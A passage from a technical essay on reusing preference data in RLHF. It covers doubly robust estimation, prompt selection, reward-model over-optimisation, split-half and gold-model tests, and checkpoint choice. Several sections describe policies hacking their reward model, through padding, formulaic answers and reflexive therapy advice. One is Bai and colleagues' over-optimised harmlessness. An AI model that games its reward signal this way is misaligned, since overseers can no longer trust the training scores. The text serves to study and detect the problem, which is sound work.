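One correct component clearly helps. But with a random preference model, the error hardly falls between 2,000 and 3,000 comparisons, although in theory it should go to zero. Xu and colleagues cap the probability ratios at 100 in that case, which probably leaves a bias that more data would not remove.

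The caps are much tighter in training, where the ratio has to stay between 0.04 and 2.5. Making each token of a 128-token summary 1% more likely makes the whole summary 3.6 times as likely. A small change in the policy can therefore reach the cap on the correction, so DRPO as implemented is only partly doubly robust.

DRPO still performs well. On summarisation, a judge from the GPT-4o family preferred it to seven variants of DPO, 57.5% to 98.5% of the time depending on the variant. On dialogue, DRPO beat PPO 57% of the time when its preference probabilities came from the reward model that PPO used. A better reward model therefore cannot explain that result, but the two methods differ in their objective and in how they use the labels during policy training.

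### Why the correction needs cross-fitting

Xu and colleagues' theory assumes that the preference model and the estimated reference policy are independent of the comparisons. They say that sample splitting and cross-fitting can provide this independence when the developer learns both from the same data. However, they don't report using folds in their experiments, and for fairness they trained all the preference models on the same dataset. Neither they nor Lin and colleagues report testing the K-fold procedure.

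Independence matters more here than for ordinary PPO, because the correction consists of the preference model's mistakes on labelled comparisons. A model that has memorised the labels makes no mistakes on them. The correction is then zero, and the doubly robust estimate falls back to the plug-in estimate, with all its error on new responses. In between, suppose the model absorbs a share $s$ of each label's surprise, as in Chernozhukov and colleagues' artificial example:

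$$z-\hat g_{\text{in}} = (1-s)\,(z-\hat g_{\text{out}}),$$

where $\hat g_{\text{in}}$ trained on the label and $\hat g_{\text{out}}$ did not. The correction shrinks by the same share. If the plug-in error is 0.1 and $s$ is one half, then even with a perfectly known reference policy an error of 0.05 remains.

Training for fewer epochs reduces $s$ without extra computation. Xu and colleagues kept their dialogue reward model from the first of three epochs, with 72.1% accuracy on held-out data, because PPO tended to collapse into repeating high-scoring tokens when the reward model had overfitted.

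Cross-fitting would bring $s$ to zero. For a comparison in fold $k$, the developer would use $\hat g_{-k}$ in both parts of the formula, and would also estimate the reference policy from the other folds if its probabilities are unknown. The developer would then use each label both to train the models for the other folds and to correct the model for its own fold, which recovers the evidence that the plain K-fold procedure discards. An experiment could isolate the effect by running DRPO twice on the same comparisons, once with $\hat g_{-k}$ and once with a model trained on a random 80% of all prompts, so that both models train on the same number of labels.

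## Choosing prompts for the policy stage

Cross-fitting makes sense when a developer has only labelled prompts, but other prompts are usually available. The policy stage doesn't need preference labels, so it can use unlabelled prompts too. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) gives the example of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million prompts from real users without preference labels.

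Suppose a company has preference comparisons for responses to 10,000 requests from its support chat. It can train the policy on the same requests, where the reward model is likely to be most accurate but has also fitted some of the noise in the labels. It can use new requests from the same chat, which are independent of that noise and, if there are many, cover more of what customers ask. Or it can use prompts from elsewhere, such as a public dataset, to cover more kinds of request, but the reward model may then have to score answers to questions unlike any it has seen. Little evidence shows which option is best, and most experiments change several things at once.

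### New prompts in two simulations

Li and colleagues compared three methods. DPO uses only the prompts and responses in the comparisons. Reward-model-based policy optimisation (RMB-PO) fits a reward model and then trains the policy on the same prompts, using the policy's own responses. RMB-PO+ uses the same kind of reward model but trains the policy on $m$ new, unlabelled prompts.

In their first task, a prompt is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly, and there are four possible responses, $a = 0, 1, 2, 3$. The true reward is

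$$r(s,a) = (a+1)\cos(\pi s) + \frac{2}{a+1}\sin(\pi s).$$

The best response is 3 for prompts below about 0.35 and 0 for prompts above that. The reward model already had the right two features and learned only their weights from 20 comparisons. It predicted 60% to 80% of its own training labels correctly. RMB-PO+ trained the policy on 200 new prompts. All three methods used a very small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), and the results are averages over ten random seeds, excluding the best and worst.

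Data from outside the comparisons still helped the reward-model-based methods when the policy used the same two features as the reward model. In a second version of the task, which swapped the sine and cosine in the policy's features, RMB-PO+ had a smaller suboptimality gap than RMB-PO. In this version, DPO's policy was close to optimal around the labelled prompts, but the two reward-model-based methods tended to do better further away.

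In the second, harder task, each prompt is a list of 50 numbers between −1 and 1, there are ten responses, and a fixed neural network supplies the true reward. The reward model and the policy are separate networks that learn their own features. With 50 comparisons, both reward-model-based methods did much better than DPO. Using twice as many new prompts as comparisons improved on RMB-PO, but adding more made little further difference.

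### Why unlabelled prompts can help

New prompts can't correct the reward model, but they can make the policy follow the reward model more closely on prompts outside the comparison data. This helps if the reward model generalises better than the policy does.

With the swapped features, for example, no policy can switch directly from response 3 to response 0 at 0.35. It must either pass through responses 2 and 1 or switch at 0.5, so it can only do better on some prompts by doing worse on others. The best compromise depends on how many prompts fall in each region. About 15% of all prompts lie between 0.35 and 0.5, but that share has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in a sample of 20 prompts, compared with 2.5 points in a sample of 200. With the larger sample, the policy can therefore reach a better compromise under the same reward model.

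The result with matching features needs a different explanation. When the features match, the policy class contains the closed-form solution for every reward model in the class, so the earlier results imply that all three methods have the same exact solution, provided the 20 prompts cover both features. Any difference between the methods must then come from optimisation that stopped before reaching that solution. This is plausible because a $\beta$ of 0.01 turns true reward weights of 1 and 2 into policy weights of 100 and 200, which gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 can take many steps to reach.

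In the neural task, the policy network can choose the highest-scoring response on all 50 labelled prompts and still behave almost arbitrarily elsewhere. Adding 100 prompts constrains its behaviour on more inputs. After that, the reward model's errors probably dominate, since 50 labels give little information about a function of 50 variables. Further prompts only help the policy copy those errors more closely.

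Li and colleagues support their experiments with a bound. Without a KL penalty, the suboptimality gap of RMB-PO is at most

$$2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s,$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ is the reward model's largest error on any prompt and response, and $\varepsilon_s$ is the error from using a finite set of prompts. A method limited to the responses in the comparisons has a third term, $2\varepsilon_a$, for the finite set of responses. New prompts are supposed to reduce $\varepsilon_s$ and leave $\varepsilon_r$ alone.

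This is a useful list of errors, but the bound doesn't imply that more prompts help. The definition of $\varepsilon_s$ takes the worst case over every policy and every reward function between 0 and 1. When prompts never repeat, as in both tasks, one of those functions is 0 on all the sampled prompts and 1 everywhere else, so $\varepsilon_s$ equals 1 however many prompts are sampled. The finite-prompt bounds described earlier avoid this by limiting the classes of policies and reward models.

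The simulations are good evidence that the number of prompts can matter, but weaker evidence about independence, because the new prompt sets were also larger. The linear comparison replaced the reward model's 20 prompts with 200 new ones, and in the neural task the smallest new set discussed was twice as large as the old one. The new prompts also came from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so neither task tests what happens when the reward model scores answers to an unfamiliar kind of request.

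### Staying with prompts the reward model knows

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's training data. They used a subset of the prompts in the 82,000 preference pairs that had trained the 72-billion-parameter reward model. RLHF was the first of several reinforcement-learning stages for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters. They explain that prompts from outside the reward model's distribution often made training unstable or even caused it to collapse, because the reward signal was inaccurate or misleading.

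They observed this in their own training but give no figures for it. The paper's RLHF ablations cover other choices, such as reward model size and techniques for stabilising training. It therefore isn't clear how unfamiliar the troublesome prompts were, or whether new prompts from the same sources as the preference pairs would also have caused trouble.

In early experiments, they found that leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF data lowered accuracy on AIME25, a mathematics competition benchmark, by 2%. They now exclude mathematics and competitive programming prompts from RLHF because a later stage can check those answers automatically. At least one of the preference datasets covers science, technology and code, so the reward model was probably trained on prompts similar to some of the excluded ones, but that alone doesn't make its scores good enough to train the policy on.

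A policy can improve in a domain even when RLHF excludes prompts from that domain. RLHF without any mathematics or programming prompts raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, from 56.7 to 67.2. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to shorter, less repetitive reasoning, which fits better within the length limit. A developer who distrusts the reward model in one domain therefore doesn't necessarily need to train on that domain to improve the policy there.

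Training on a domain with the wrong reward can substantially lower performance in that domain. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit, the same model fell from 70.8 to 50.1 during RLHF. The reported causes were that the RLHF prompts resembled the test prompts and that the reward model favoured qualities that conflicted with strict obedience. A later stage that used automatic checks of the instructions raised the score above its original level.

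The warning about unfamiliar prompts may apply less to pipelines that use a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues ran RLHF without one, though they recommend adding it when training collapses early.

The reward model's size mattered too. In experiments with a different 7-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size, the best checkpoint before collapse came at step 350. Changing how the loss was averaged moved it to step 550, and limiting extreme rewards moved it to step 950. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model was stable without these measures. So a weak reward model can destabilise training by itself, partly because the policy's responses become unlike the reward model's training data even when the prompts do not.

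Reuse probably had only small drawbacks in this case. The reward model was trained for a single epoch, because longer training gave worse results, so it had little opportunity to memorise individual labels. The prompts for supervised fine-tuning were, however, kept separate from those for reinforcement learning, to stop the policy from relying on memorised answers. That separation prevents a different overlap from the one between reward learning and reinforcement learning, and a pipeline can control either overlap without controlling the other.

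### More prompts without better results

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200,000 prompts for the policy stage and tracked the policy's performance as PPO trained on them. The reward model's score rose steadily, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench and on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose quickly at first and then almost levelled off. They conclude that current RLHF doesn't benefit much from more prompts.

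That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment showed. The experiment followed training over time rather than comparing policies trained on, say, 20,000 and 200,000 prompts for the same number of steps. By the time the later prompts were used, the policy had moved away from its starting point, and the reward model may have been less reliable for its responses. Cycling through the first 20,000 prompts ten times might have produced the same plateau, or a decline.

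Their other results suggest that the reward model limited the policy's performance. The policy's average score on five benchmarks was 50.7 before PPO. PPO with four sampled responses per prompt and a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 52.3, and sampling sixteen raised it to 53.0. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, four responses gave 53.5 and sixteen gave 53.6.

New prompts were much more useful for reward learning. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to up to 11,000 mathematics questions, labelled for correctness, and varied the number of questions and of solutions per question. For a given dataset size, more questions with fewer solutions each consistently worked better. For example, 5 solutions to each of 11,000 questions are better than 40 solutions to each of 1,375, although both sets contain 55,000 examples. They recommend collecting as much varied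 data as possible for the reward model and a moderate number of good prompts for the policy. A developer with new prompts and money for labels should therefore consider labelling some of the prompts before using them all for PPO.

In a larger trial with a similar outcome, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million new prompts to ByteDance's existing one million (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The policy, which had about 25 billion parameters, reached an overall test score of 37.7, the same as with the original million prompts. Its scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

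To find out why, they looked at the scores of the policy's responses to the new prompts. For most tasks, their reward model compares a response with a reference answer and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the two are equally good. The reference is a verified solution for reasoning tasks and, for other tasks, the best of several responses from the model before PPO, as chosen by a separate reward model. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. Beating such references that often is suspicious, and when the researchers read the responses, many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The policy was exploiting the reward model more often in responses with higher scores.

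This is the same effect as in the example of ten equal responses, but for whole prompts. Suppose that differences in prompt scores come from true quality and reward-model error, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Then half of any excess over the mean score is error, on average, so a prompt that scores 0.3 above the mean is overrated by an average of 0.15.

Their remedy, called Pre-PPO, keeps only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, after adjusting for differences between task domains, and adds them to the original million. For a policy with about 150 billion parameters, Pre-PPO raised the overall score on a harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. When the policy also trained on mathematics and programming first, the score rose to 35.4, and human evaluators also preferred this combined method. For the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave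 worse results than keeping 10%.

These figures show that adding prompts in order of their scores stopped helping early. Separating the effect of the selected prompts' quality from the effect of their number would also require a run with a random tenth of the new prompts. Some of the low-scoring prompts may be difficult ones that the policy could still have learned from. Selection also changes the distribution of prompts. If the developer fixes the scoring policy and the cut-off in advance, the selected prompts are still independent draws given the reward model, but they represent low-scoring prompts rather than everything that users ask.

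### Familiar prompts, unfamiliar responses

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) help to explain why neither familiar prompts nor a large number of them guarantees a good reward signal. They used separate datasets of questions from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites for supervised fine-tuning, reward learning and reinforcement learning. They trained ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality, all based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and ran PPO on the pairings. Beyond a certain point, improving the reward model or the starting policy no longer improved the final policy.

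In a first check, neither model seemed to have trouble with prompts from the other datasets, which came from the same source as its own. On the reinforcement learning prompts, the policy kept 96% of the quality it had on the fine-tuning prompts. The reward model distinguished preferred answers from worse ones about as well on the other two datasets as on its own.

In one study, the reward model had trouble with the policies' responses. Two policies of different quality each answered 1,000 of the reinforcement-learning prompts, and people chose the better answer in each pair. The study's best reward model disagreed with people about 40% of the time, and scaling the base model from 7 to 70 billion parameters left that rate almost unchanged. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because people also disagree with each other. A pair of answers from two trained policies may also be harder to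 rank than a good answer and a deliberately weaker one. Even so, 60% agreement is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

A reward model that was trained on a prompt, or is accurate on that prompt's labelled answers, may still score the policy's answers to it inaccurately. A developer can check this by labelling some of the policy's answers to the candidate prompts.

Lu and colleagues turned this idea into SEAM, an automatic score for prompts. For each prompt with a known good answer, they construct up to 30 worse answers. They calculate how much higher the reward model scores each worse answer than the good one, counting zero if the ranking is right, and weight this gap by how likely the policy is to produce the worse answer. A prompt scores badly if the reward model overrates bad answers that the policy might produce.

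Removing the worst 20% of prompts by this measure improved the final policy, by 4.5% according to the paper's summary. Removing a random 20% made no significant difference, so the improvement did not come from simply having fewer prompts. This also suggests that the number of prompts did not limit this pipeline. The best version of SEAM used GPT-4 to write the worse answers. The version that generated them by adversarial attack helped least, apparently because the policy would rarely produce such unnatural text.

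Pre-PPO and SEAM both remove prompts on which the reward model is likely to overrate the policy's answers. SEAM measures this risk more directly but needs a good answer to every prompt, while Pre-PPO needs only the reward model's scores. Neither rule depends on whether the prompt appeared in reward learning, and the experiments with SEAM did not include a policy trained on the prompts used to train the reward model.

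### When a prompt needs a reference answer

Some newer reward models need a reference answer for each policy-stage prompt. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes POLAR, which scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt. Shen and colleagues' reward model also needs a reference. Before either model can be used with a prompt from a usage log, a person or a strong language model has to supply a good answer.

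This makes the labelled prompts more tempting to reuse, since they come with a preferred answer. In POLAR's fine-tuning, for example, people rank three responses to each prompt, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst, using the best as the reference. A developer could use that best response as the reference again during policy training, but the policy stage would then reuse the labels as well as the prompts. If a labeller mistakenly ranked a poor answer first, the error would influence the reward model and also set the target for the policy.

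POLAR's pre-training could expose a reward model to the policy-stage prompts without reusing any preference labels. Before fine-tuning, the reward model trains on responses that many different language models wrote to the same prompts. In each example, two responses come from one model and a third from another, and the reward model learns to score the pair from the same model higher than a pair from different models. This requires no labelling, so a developer could include the prompts intended for the policy stage. The reward model would then have trained on those prompts with a wide range of responses, without fitting any human label noise on them.

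Dou and colleagues report that POLAR raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.36% to 56.33%. That gain comes from the complete training method, so we can't tell from it how much wider familiarity contributed. Prompts can also recur across three stages of such a pipeline: pre-training, fine-tuning on human rankings, and policy training. Sharing prompts between pre-training and policy training is the mildest overlap because it involves no human labels.

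### Separating independence, number and match

Changing the prompts can make them independent of the labels that trained the reward model, and can change their number and how closely they match the reward model's training distribution. The table lists what differed in each comparison.

| Comparison | What differed |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: the labelled prompts, or more new ones | Independence and number |
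| Wang and colleagues: familiar prompts, or unfamiliar ones (no figures) | Independence and match, perhaps number |
| Hou and colleagues: earlier or later in training | Number and amount of optimisation |
| Shen and colleagues: one million prompts, or six million | Number and mix of tasks |
| Lu and colleagues: prompts removed by SEAM, or at random | How reliable the reward model is on the prompts that remain |

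No row in the table isolates the effect of independence. To isolate it, a developer could take 20,000 prompts from one source, remove near-duplicates and randomly split the rest into halves A and B. The developer would collect comparisons on both halves in the same way, fit one reward model to each half's comparisons, and then train four policies.

| | Policy trains on A | Policy trains on B |
|---|---|---|
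| Reward model fitted to A | Reused prompts | Fresh prompts |
| Reward model fitted to B | Fresh prompts | Reused prompts |

The effect of independence is the average quality of the two policies trained on fresh prompts minus that of the two trained on reused prompts. Each reward model and each half of the prompts appears once in each pair, so if one reward model is better or one half is easier to learn from, the difference largely cancels. All four policies should have the same number of rollouts, KL penalty and stopping rule. People should judge the policies' answers to a third set of prompts, and the developer should repeat the training with several random seeds because RLHF runs vary a lot.

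Training two more policies for each reward model would show the other effects, those of prompt number and match. One policy would train on 50,000 new prompts from the original source, with the total number of rollouts unchanged so that more prompts don't also mean more optimisation. The other would train on 10,000 prompts from a different source. Each would be compared with the policy trained on 10,000 fresh prompts from the original source.

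Even the main comparison combines two opposing effects of reuse, fitted label noise and greater familiarity. A developer needs the net effect to choose prompts, but a researcher could separate the two by following Wolf and colleagues in replacing the human labellers with a large gold reward model, then running the experiment twice. In one run, each label would be a random draw with the Bradley-Terry probability. In the other, the reward model would train on that probability directly, which removes the label noise and leaves the expected training loss unchanged. Any effect of reuse in the second run would come from familiarity, and the difference in that effect between the runs would come from label noise.

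Whether fresh prompts work better than reused ones will probably depend on how long the reward model trains. After one epoch, as in Nemotron-Cascade, it may have fit so little noise that reuse is harmless or even helpful. After five epochs on a small dataset, fresh prompts could have a clear advantage, so the experiment should include both training setups.

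## Testing whether reuse has done harm

Few developers will train four policies just to measure the effect of reuse. Most have one policy and want to know what, if anything, went wrong with it. Its training scores can look good even if the reward model fitted noise in its labels, the policy overfitted to its training prompts, or the policy found a kind of response that the reward model overrates on every prompt. Independent data prevent some of these problems, but not all.

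### Three failures and their signs

An overfitted reward model predicts its own training comparisons much better than comparisons it hasn't seen. A few hundred reserved comparisons are enough to check for this before policy training starts. Giving half the labels to the policy stage makes overfitting more likely, because the reward model has less data to learn from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, but one pass over four times as many did much better. Using fresh prompts for the policy stage keeps the policy away from the particular answers whose labels the reward model memorised, but doesn't repair the reward model.

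If a policy has overfitted its training prompts, the same reward model will score it higher on those prompts than on held-out ones. Using more prompts or making fewer passes over them prevents this. Whether the prompts were also used in reward learning makes little difference, because a policy can fit new prompts just as closely if it trains on them often enough.

Over-optimisation leaves no such difference between the two sets. If the reward model overrates long answers and the policy has learned to pad, the policy pads its answers to reserved prompts too, so the score rises on both sets while people like the answers less. Detecting this requires a different judge, either a second reward model or, better, people. Training the policy on prompts that the reward model wasn't trained on doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used one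 half of a helpfulness dataset for the reward model and the other half for the policy, and the policies still came to overuse formulaic answer formats.

*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF, distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation by the metric. Overfitting means doing worse on new data by the same metric, whereas over-optimisation means doing well by a metric that was never quite right. The distinction is less clear in RLHF, where the metric is a reward model and label noise is one reason it is wrong. If a reward model overrates long answers because a few dozen labels happened to favour them, more labels of the same kind will correct it, but they will reinforce the error if labellers consistently prefer long answers that users don't want.

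### Splitting the comparisons in half

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test for over-optimisation at Anthropic. The researchers split their comparisons 50:50, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The policies and reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, the researchers subtracted from each model's scores its average on a common set of held-out samples.

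The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's average score was higher. Larger reward models were more robust. The gap shows that the first model overstated the policy's progress, but a policy can keep improving while such a gap widens. Each reward model was also trained on only half the labels, so one trained on the whole dataset might well have stayed accurate for longer.

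Bai and colleagues regard human comparisons of snapshots from the whole training run as the rigorous test, and ran one on their later models. The reward model's scores on held-out prompts predicted much more progress than crowdworkers' choices showed. A significant part of the discrepancy came from the prompts. Each held-out prompt was a conversation written with other models, to which the policy added only the last reply, whereas the crowdworkers talked with the tested models from the beginning. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' own conversations instead, the predictions came closer to the human results. Held-out prompts can therefore still misrepresent how people use the model.

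An average over all prompts can also hide over-optimisation. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, for example advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. When they scored the policy separately on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, its harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside the usual range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. This check needs no new labels, so a developer can run it throughout training.

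### Why two halves share errors

Bai and colleagues warned that their two reward models might fail in correlated ways. A random split makes the noise in the two sets of labels independent, but the same labellers judged both halves, the same language models wrote the responses, and developers usually start both reward models from the same pretrained network.

Comparing scores with a second model can understate the inflation. In the example of ten equally good responses, the first model's winner scored 0.77 too high on average. If the two models' errors are jointly normal with equal spread and correlation $\rho$, the second model also overrates that winner, by $0.77\rho$ on average. With $\rho=0.6$ this is 0.46, so the average gap between the two models' scores is 0.31, less than half of the true inflation, and with $\rho=1$ the gap is zero.

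Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of the correlation comes from pretraining. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when one reward model picked the best of many responses, others from the same pretraining run scored that response higher than models from different runs did, even at the largest size. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore suggest that Bai and colleagues' experiment may understate the problem, since both of its reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

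A different random seed isn't always enough either. Some errors appeared in every reward model, such as giving a high score to a long answer that didn't address the question. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 study, offers one explanation. It examined four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset and found imbalances in the data that could teach them the same shortcuts.

Reward models also inherit preferences from their base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom". In the researchers' own training runs, such differences persisted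 across data sources and quantities. A second reward model should therefore start from a different base model, and ideally learn from separately collected labels. Some of the disagreement between the two reward models will then come from their base models rather than from label noise, so it doesn't prove that the first model is wrong.

### A gold model in place of people

Human labels at every stage of training would settle most of these questions, but they cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and reserved 10% of the pairs for testing. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the gold model's labels. They then optimised against the smaller models using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the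 highest score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

By these formulas, best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and PPO loses it at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with $n$ up to 60,000.

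If the reward model's errors were independent normal noise added to normally distributed true rewards, harder optimisation would make the gold score rise more slowly than the learned score, but never fall. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall in the gold score to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. A second score that rises more slowly than the learned score may therefore reflect only noise, but a fall suggests that the policy is producing responses that the reward model cannot score reliably.

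"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence than training without one, so the penalty worked like early stopping, although the paper cautions that this may depend on its settings. PPO also reached a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation. Developers can therefore compare KL divergences within one method, but a limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

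Recent work has linked that limit to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as independent normal rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ allow an average gain of at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. They recommend a KL budget that grows like $\log(pM)$. With $p=0.01$, that is 4.6 for 10,000 comparisons and 6.9 for 100,000, so ten times as many labels justify only slightly more optimisation.

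They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 separate prompts, the highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. The pattern held slightly less closely when label noise changed about a third of the preferences.

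The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of labels than the formula suggests. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The growth may therefore come as much from new prompts as from new labels. The theorem also explains a plateau rather than a decline, because its reward model is the average true reward given the data, which no policy can exploit on average. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and reweighted samples from the starting policy, so the KL budget may not suit PPO.

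The rise and fall also appears when developers replace the learned reward model with a rubric, a list of written criteria that a grader checks. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%.

### A test protocol

A developer with 10,000 comparisons could combine these methods as follows.

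1. Before training anything, reserve 2,500 comparisons to fit a second reward model and 500 to check both models. Split by prompt and keep near-duplicates together. Reserve two further sets of 500 unlabelled prompts, one for tracking and one for the final evaluation.
2. Fit the second reward model from a different base model. Rescale both models' scores so that their predicted probabilities match the labels on the 500 checking comparisons as well as possible.
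3. At fixed intervals during policy training, sample responses to some training prompts and to the tracking prompts. Score them with both reward models and plot the scores against KL divergence.
4. After training, ask people to compare the final policy's responses with the starting policy's on the last set of prompts.

Reserving 3,000 of the 10,000 comparisons for the test raises the reward error by 20% if that error is of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the best achievable gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, the gain falls by only 2%. After the test, the developer can refit the reward model to all 10,000 comparisons and repeat the training with the same settings. Step 4 should then use the repeated run, since it produces the policy people will get.

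A second model fitted to 2,500 comparisons may also respond weakly to real improvements. Bai and colleagues found that smaller reward models separated good policies from bad ones less sharply, and too few labels could have the same effect. A gap between the two models' scores that opens at the start of training therefore isn't evidence of over-optimisation. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, corrects for this with a "regret gap", which uses the first tenth of training to estimate how fast the optimised score rises relative to a trusted one. If that ratio is 1.5 and the optimised and trusted scores later rise by 3.0 and 1.2 in total, the regret gap is $3.0-1.5\times1.2=1.2$. The paper also tracks the correlation between the two scores over recent responses, which can mislead on its own because it stays near 1 if the reward model overrates every response by the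 same growing amount.

Suppose the test gives the following average probabilities that the final policy's response beats the starting policy's. The reward models' figures are predictions, and the human figure is the observed win rate.

| Judge | Training prompts | Reserved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First reward model, used in training | 88% | 83% |
| Second reward model | 78% | 75% |
| People | not measured | 65% |

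The policy has improved, but by much less than its own reward model predicts. On the reserved prompts, this first model overestimates the improvement by 18 points. Comparing it with the second model reveals 8 of those points, and the other 10 come from errors that both models share.

The training prompts show whether reuse itself did harm. Both models rate the policy higher there, and the second model's 3-point difference is probably real, since the policy has practised on those prompts. The first model finds a difference of 5 points. It alone trained on those prompts' labels, so the extra 2 points suggest that the policy has learned some of their noise:

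$$(88-78)-(83-75)=2.$$

A negative result would mean that the first model is more accurate on familiar prompts, so reuse may have helped. The comparison requires that both sets of prompts come from the same source and that the second model was trained on neither. It also requires enough prompts to keep the standard error small. With 500 prompts in each set, the standard error is about 1 point if the difference between the two models' predictions has a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts.

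With human judgements on 500 prompts, the 65% has a margin of error of about 4 points. These judgements can't show whether the policy was better earlier in training, so the developer should also have people judge at least one earlier snapshot. People could also compare pairs of the final policy's own responses, which would test the reward model on exactly the responses it has to score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) ran this check every 50 steps, with a gold model in place of people. Ordinary test accuracy can overstate how well the reward model judges the policy's responses. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons of responses from their initial models, but only 67% accurate on those from their later RLHF policies.

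### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers often save the policy at intervals and keep the checkpoint with the best evaluation score. Selecting it this way makes its score too high on average. In the PAC-Bayes bound from Tang and colleagues, choosing among $M$ checkpoints adds $\log M$ under the square root. With 500 prompts, a 5% failure probability and no KL penalty, the prompt part of the bound is 0.071 for one preset checkpoint, 0.090 for the best of 20 and 0.098 for the best of 100. Their simpler bound for a single preset policy gives 0.066. The correction for choosing among checkpoints requires that the candidates not depend on the evaluation prompts. Saving a checkpoint every 500 steps meets this condition, as does stopping early if $M$ counts every checkpoint the run could have reached. Changing the learning rate after looking at the evaluation scores violates it.

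The typical excess is smaller than the increase in the bound might suggest. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, an average over 500 prompts has a standard error of 0.013. The best of 20 equally good checkpoints would then score 0.025 too high on average if their errors were independent. Checkpoints from one run answer the same prompts in similar ways, so their errors are correlated, and with a correlation of 0.9 the excess falls to 0.008. Aouad and colleagues chose the best $n$ on the same 128 prompts they report, so their peak gold scores have a small bias of this kind.

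Scoring the chosen checkpoint on a final set of untouched prompts removes the bias from the reported score. The choice of checkpoint doesn't depend on these prompts, so the bound for a single policy applies, which is again 0.066 with 500 new prompts. The new prompts should be collected in addition to the original 500, because splitting the original set in half would give a bound of 0.094, worse than the 0.090 that the split was meant to improve. If the developer retrains after seeing the final score, the next policy needs a new set of untouched prompts.

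Using untouched prompts doesn't correct the reward model's errors, though. The reward model used in training will often score the last checkpoint highest, even though that checkpoint may be the most over-optimised. The second reward model is better for choosing a checkpoint, and choosing among 20 exploits its errors far less than training against it would. People should then provide the final score, since the second model was used to make the choice.

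### Matching symptoms to remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
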